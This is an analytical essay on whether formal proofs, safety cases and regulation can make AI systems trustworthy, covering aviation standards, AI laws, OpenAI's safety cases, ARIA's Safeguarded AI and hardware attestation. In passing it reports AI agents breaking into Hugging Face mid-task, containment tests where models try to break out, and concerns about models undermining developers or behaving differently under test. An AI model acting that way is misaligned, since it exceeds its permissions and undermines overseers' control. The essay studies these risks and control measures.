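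Regulation could change this. *Keep the Future Human* calls for hard global limits that hold AI's general capability at about the human level, with the option of going further later. Such limits would have to cover competitors in other countries too. Proofs are also taking less time to produce, as the four weeks DeepMind needed for Signal suggest, so verified tools should become more competitive wherever a specification exists. The best evidence would be what organisations buy when verified and unverified products do the same job, and whether they choose differently once they have to pay for the harm they cause.

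### From tools to agents

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a trivial loop is enough to turn a tool into an agent. The writer Gwern Branwen made a broader economic argument in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An AI system that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act, so an agent that acts by itself is faster and cheaper. Agents can also learn better, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to spend time on.

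Requiring a person to approve each step can make an AI system much slower than an agent that acts on its own. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and the system needs one second for each. An agent finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person spends five minutes approving each step, approval alone takes about 83 hours. People could approve only the riskiest steps, but then the system acts as an agent for the others.

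Supporters of tools largely accept that tools can become agents. Bengio and colleagues say that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to reach a goal and feeding it the results of each action. They want guardrails, secure access and laws to prevent this. LawZero is also working on ways to build agents on top of the predictor, but its safety case doesn't cover those agents. Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and expects people to build general agents unless somebody prevents it.

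Drexler's claim that such agents offer no compelling value is also harder to defend for individuals than for the economy as a whole. Specialised services might produce everything people need, but someone may still want an agent that makes money for them with little supervision. Drexler describes money-maximising agents as a particularly difficult problem.

The spread of language-model agents since 2023 supports Gwern's prediction, though it doesn't show that every tool will become an agent. AlphaFold has remained a predictor, and a company that only wants to handle refunds has little reason to give its system wider powers. Researchers could track products that start with strict limits and record how many lose them, and whether they do so because customers want more speed or because the limits block useful work.

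### General AI behind a checker

The most promising answer is to have a general model search for a narrow product, such as a program, a design or a schedule, which people use only after a trusted checker has accepted a proof about it. Society then benefits from the model's abilities without having to trust its intentions for that result.

Ammann's programme has moved in this direction. It began in 2024 with plans to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits under mathematical guarantees. Because frontier models improved faster than expected, the programme shifted £18 million from training its own models to building tools that many AI agents can use to produce verified work. It also focused first on cybersecurity, where verification is badly needed and has strong prospects. That choice suggests that even the approach's supporters don't expect it to spread evenly across medicine,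 science and industry.

The approach also doesn't stop the general model from doing harm while it works. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the middle of a task, so a proof about the finished result would have come too late. Developers therefore have to contain the model as well as check its output. Ammann accepts that the benefit from such agents still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are, and lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

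## Who could require such proofs, and who could check them?

A proof checker protects the public only if someone with enough power requires its use. Aviation regulators have that power, and since the early 2010s they have had agreed rules for accepting a proof as evidence.

### Aircraft and secure devices

The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, sorts programs into five levels by what a failure could cause. At the top level, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, the developer has to meet 71 objectives. Most developers do so with reviews and tests. A supplement, DO-333, lets them use proofs for some objectives instead. Airbus had replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs for the A380 before the supplement existed.

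DO-333 requires the developer to justify every assumption and explain why the method is sound. The developer must also show that the requirements are complete and that the program has no surplus code, which may do something nobody asked for. Testers normally check for this by measuring which parts of the program their tests have run, but a proof doesn't run the program, so the developer must use other methods. DO-333 still requires some tests on the aircraft's actual computer.

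The Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, has seven levels of assurance. The highest requires a formal model of the security policy, a formal specification and a formal high-level design, with proofs that these agree. It doesn't require a proof about the code itself, so the seL4 proofs go further in that respect. The few products that have reached this level include data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Governments generally recognise one another's certificates only up to level 2, so even a level 7 certificate may count for little abroad.

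Neural networks fit these standards badly because engineers are supposed to trace each piece of code to a requirement, and nobody can do that for a network's parameters. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written separate guidance on machine learning. Its 2024 version covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and treats formal methods as one possible way to show that a network is stable. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace also tried such methods on a network that predicts wear in aircraft parts. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI, which also leave out the most autonomous systems.

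### What the law requires of AI developers

No comparable rule exists for the most capable general-purpose models. The main laws in Europe and the United States require documents, tests and reports:

| Law | Systems covered | What the developer must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Systems for hiring, credit, critical infrastructure and other listed uses | Manage risks, document the system, and make it suitably accurate and robust | Often the developer, sometimes an outside body |
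| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Mainly models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks and report incidents | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for large companies | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | State officials |
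| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same models | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | A new state office |

None of these laws requires a formal proof. A developer could include one in its documentation, and a future technical standard under the EU Act could give credit for it, as DO-333 does. In practice, companies describe their procedures instead. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and European law in mind, explains how the company assesses and reduces serious risks, and draws on management standards such as ISO 42001.

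The American laws also leave most of the initiative to the company, which writes the framework it must then follow. The state can sue later. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in autumn 2026, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### Proposals to reverse the burden of proof

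Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to carry the burden of proof for any system above a certain level of risk. The developer would have to show that the system is safe, instead of a regulator having to show that it is dangerous.

Tegmark's proposed ban on artificial general intelligence without safety bounds is stricter. He first says that the bounds should be provable, and then that they should at least be quantitative. His comparison with medicines supports only the second version, because drug companies measure side effects in trials rather than prove limits on them. Trials work because later patients react much like earlier ones, and because a drug doesn't act differently when it is being tested. An AI system might, and no feasible trial could rule out very rare disasters. A law that required only measured rates would therefore miss the failures that worry Tegmark most. Requiring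 proved bounds on harm would in effect ban today's general-purpose agents, since nobody can supply such bounds. Tegmark might welcome that, but legislators should know whether the law they are voting on requires proof or only measurement.

Safety cases are a compromise. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that the system poses no unacceptable risk. A safety case for an agent that handles refunds might claim that the agent never pays out money against the company's rules, and support the claim in four parts:

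- The rules forbid every payment that the company wants to prevent. Staff have reviewed them, and outsiders have looked for gaps.
- The checker allows only payments that the rules permit. A formal proof establishes this.
- The agent can't make a payment without going through the checker. Security testers have tried to find a way round it.
- The checker in use is the one in the proof. Engineers have compared the two.

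The proof fully establishes the second part of the claim but doesn't support the other parts, and the claim fails if any part fails. Tegmark said he didn't mean proof "in the weak sense of persuading some judge". But a safety case is meant to persuade a judge, so its value depends on who the judge is and what the judge can see.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

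The proposed measures are mostly tests, records and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include checking training data for tasks that reward cheating, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, and attacking the test environments to find gaps. The guidelines cover only training, not use of the finished model. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. If nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

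OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how, by November, the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Formal proof could contribute most to this containment, because a later model may find escapes that the attacking models missed, and engineers have already proved that the seL4 kernel can isolate programs from one another.

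These reviews are internal, so the company is judging itself. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work inside the company. Depending on the task, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, and may talk to the researchers. ITPro notes that OpenAI linked the arrangement to its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

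Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine four claims, one of which is that training didn't encourage models to undermine their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they lack the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. That criticism seems fair, but outsiders who can read the source code can check a safety case much better than those who can only question the finished model.

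### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding agency, made the most direct attempt to create demand for proofs. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the paper on guaranteed safe AI. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", a verified system that would let an AI system's decisions through only with a quantitative guarantee. Demonstrations in energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications were supposed to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind such a gatekeeper.

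The plan included giving £18 million to a single non-profit to develop the necessary machine learning, but ARIA cancelled that part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models would probably soon have the abilities he had wanted to pay for. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would fund none of the applicants, and he quickly agreed when a colleague asked why they didn't simply stop.

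ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems. The programme had hoped to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. According to Ammann's programme, developers had made high-risk AI openly available, contrary to the assumption that they might not. A gatekeeper can't reduce the danger much if people can get the same model without one.

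Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple, who became its technical adviser. In her revised plan of May 2026, Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and would spend the £18 million on verification tools. It had the clearest plan for making proofs a condition of deployment, but now it mainly helps people who want proofs without being required to have them.

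The new work has a sensible design. Ammann's £20 million call for proposals offers to fund three to six "blue teams" that build security software with machine-checked proofs, and one independent "red team" that attacks it. Each cycle lasts eight weeks, with six for building and proving, one for the attack and one for review. The red team can watch the whole process, and its job includes finding gaps in the specifications and in the trusted base. Dalrymple's favourite first target was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now communicate over the internet instead of their own wires. Even success would have a limited effect, since by the call's estimate only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks on software alone, without tricking people or compromising suppliers.

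There are few results so far. The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, but by early December Ammann's programme had not publicly named the teams. Applicants in the autumn round were due to hear on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. In the earlier work on applications, a team led by the start-up HASH has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains work. It is still testing products with industrial partners. The attack reports will be more useful than further benchmark scores, because they will show how verified software holds up against people who are paid to break it.

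### Matching a proof to a machine

Suppose a laboratory buys a DNA synthesis machine with a valid proof that its software never makes a sequence on a list of pathogens. Anyone can run the proof through a checker. But the proof is about a mathematical description of the machine, and running the checker doesn't show whether the actual machine matches it. The manufacturer may have installed a newer version of the software, or somebody may have added a hidden way to bypass the controls.

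Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that proofs would help parties who distrust each other to cooperate, since everyone could check the proofs. Critics replied that such checking works for theorems but not for machines. An inspector would have to compare the circuits, wiring and software with the description, and keep doing so, because the owner could change something the next day. The user of a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect anything. The critics concluded that guarantees about deployed systems need intensive, continuous inspection, with access to hardware, source code and designs. They doubted that leading AI companies would agree, and warned that such access would create security risks.

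OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors show that a leading company will accept part of this, at least for a few months and on its own terms. Inspectors could also do less by hand if the hardware provided some of the evidence. In remote attestation, a special chip reports which software a computer has loaded. A bank that wants to know whether a distant server runs a verified checker could proceed as follows:

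1. The bank sends the server a new random number.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the loaded software, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the software. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key from the manufacturer.
3. The bank verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one for the software in the proof.

The random number stops the server's operator from replaying an old answer. Confidential computing adds encrypted memory, so the operator can't easily see or change what the program is doing. Recent Intel and AMD processors and Nvidia AI chips offer both features.

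For a DNA machine, however, the fingerprint identifies the software but not the pumps and valves. The bank also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the secret key has to stay secret. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted such keys from current Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. An operator with a stolen key can sign a false report. The attack requires physical access to the computer, and the manufacturers say they don't protect against physical attacks. This is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre and fears remote hackers, but it is a serious gap when the party under inspection is the operator, who always has physical access. Supporters of provable hardware propose sensors that erase the keys when somebody tampers with the device, but an inspector would have to trust those too.

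Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trusting the hardware. An AI company publishes a fingerprint of its secret model. With each answer, it sends a mathematical proof that a model with this fingerprint produces this answer to the user's question. The user can check the proof without learning anything else about the model. But producing the proofs is slow. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. If an agent runs such a model 1,000 times during a task, proving every run could take about ten days. Newer methods are faster, but producing a proof still takes far more computing than running the model. The proof also doesn't show that the answer is safe or that the company isn't running other models elsewhere.

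ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the plan for a related programme, calls trusted hardware and this kind of cryptography increasingly practical. Ammann is more cautious and says adapting them to proofs about large systems needs further work. She writes that a proof's worth depends on "the set of parties willing to act on it", such as a regulator who accepts a company's safety case.

Matching is much easier when the proof is about a safeguard, because the bank then only has to recognise the small program that enforces the limit, however often the company replaces the model. Somebody still has to inspect the network around that program to make sure the model has no other way out.

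### Who sets the acceptable risk

Even if a proof matches the machine perfectly, there is still the question of who chose the requirement. Regulators arrived at aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours by a rough calculation. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. For new aircraft to do no worse, all their systems together could cause at most one accident in ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, a number they admitted was arbitrary, and divided the allowed rate by 100.

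The method starts from a risk that passengers already accepted, but AI has no such record for its worst failures. A low limit per task can also allow many violations in total. If a company proves that its agent breaks a rule at most once in a million tasks, a customer with 1,000 tasks a year will probably never notice a violation. With a billion tasks a day across all customers, the same limit allows 1,000 violations a day. A company may find the rate per task acceptable, but a regulator has to consider the daily total, including harm to people who never chose to use the agent.

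Ammann's programme includes research on how groups with different interests could agree on specifications and risks, through public deliberation or formal bargaining methods. This is worth doing early, because otherwise the engineers who write the proofs will choose the requirements themselves, and they will tend to choose ones they can prove.

Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Under the proposal, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would concern whether people can reliably monitor a model. The company had earlier called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous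 AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Such standards could define when a test is enough and when a proof is required.

OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from letting a model reason step by step. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A regulator who relied on such figures could not tell whether a company had reached the threshold at which it must demonstrate its safeguards.

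OpenAI says society should decide how far AI may go beyond human intelligence. Its proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.
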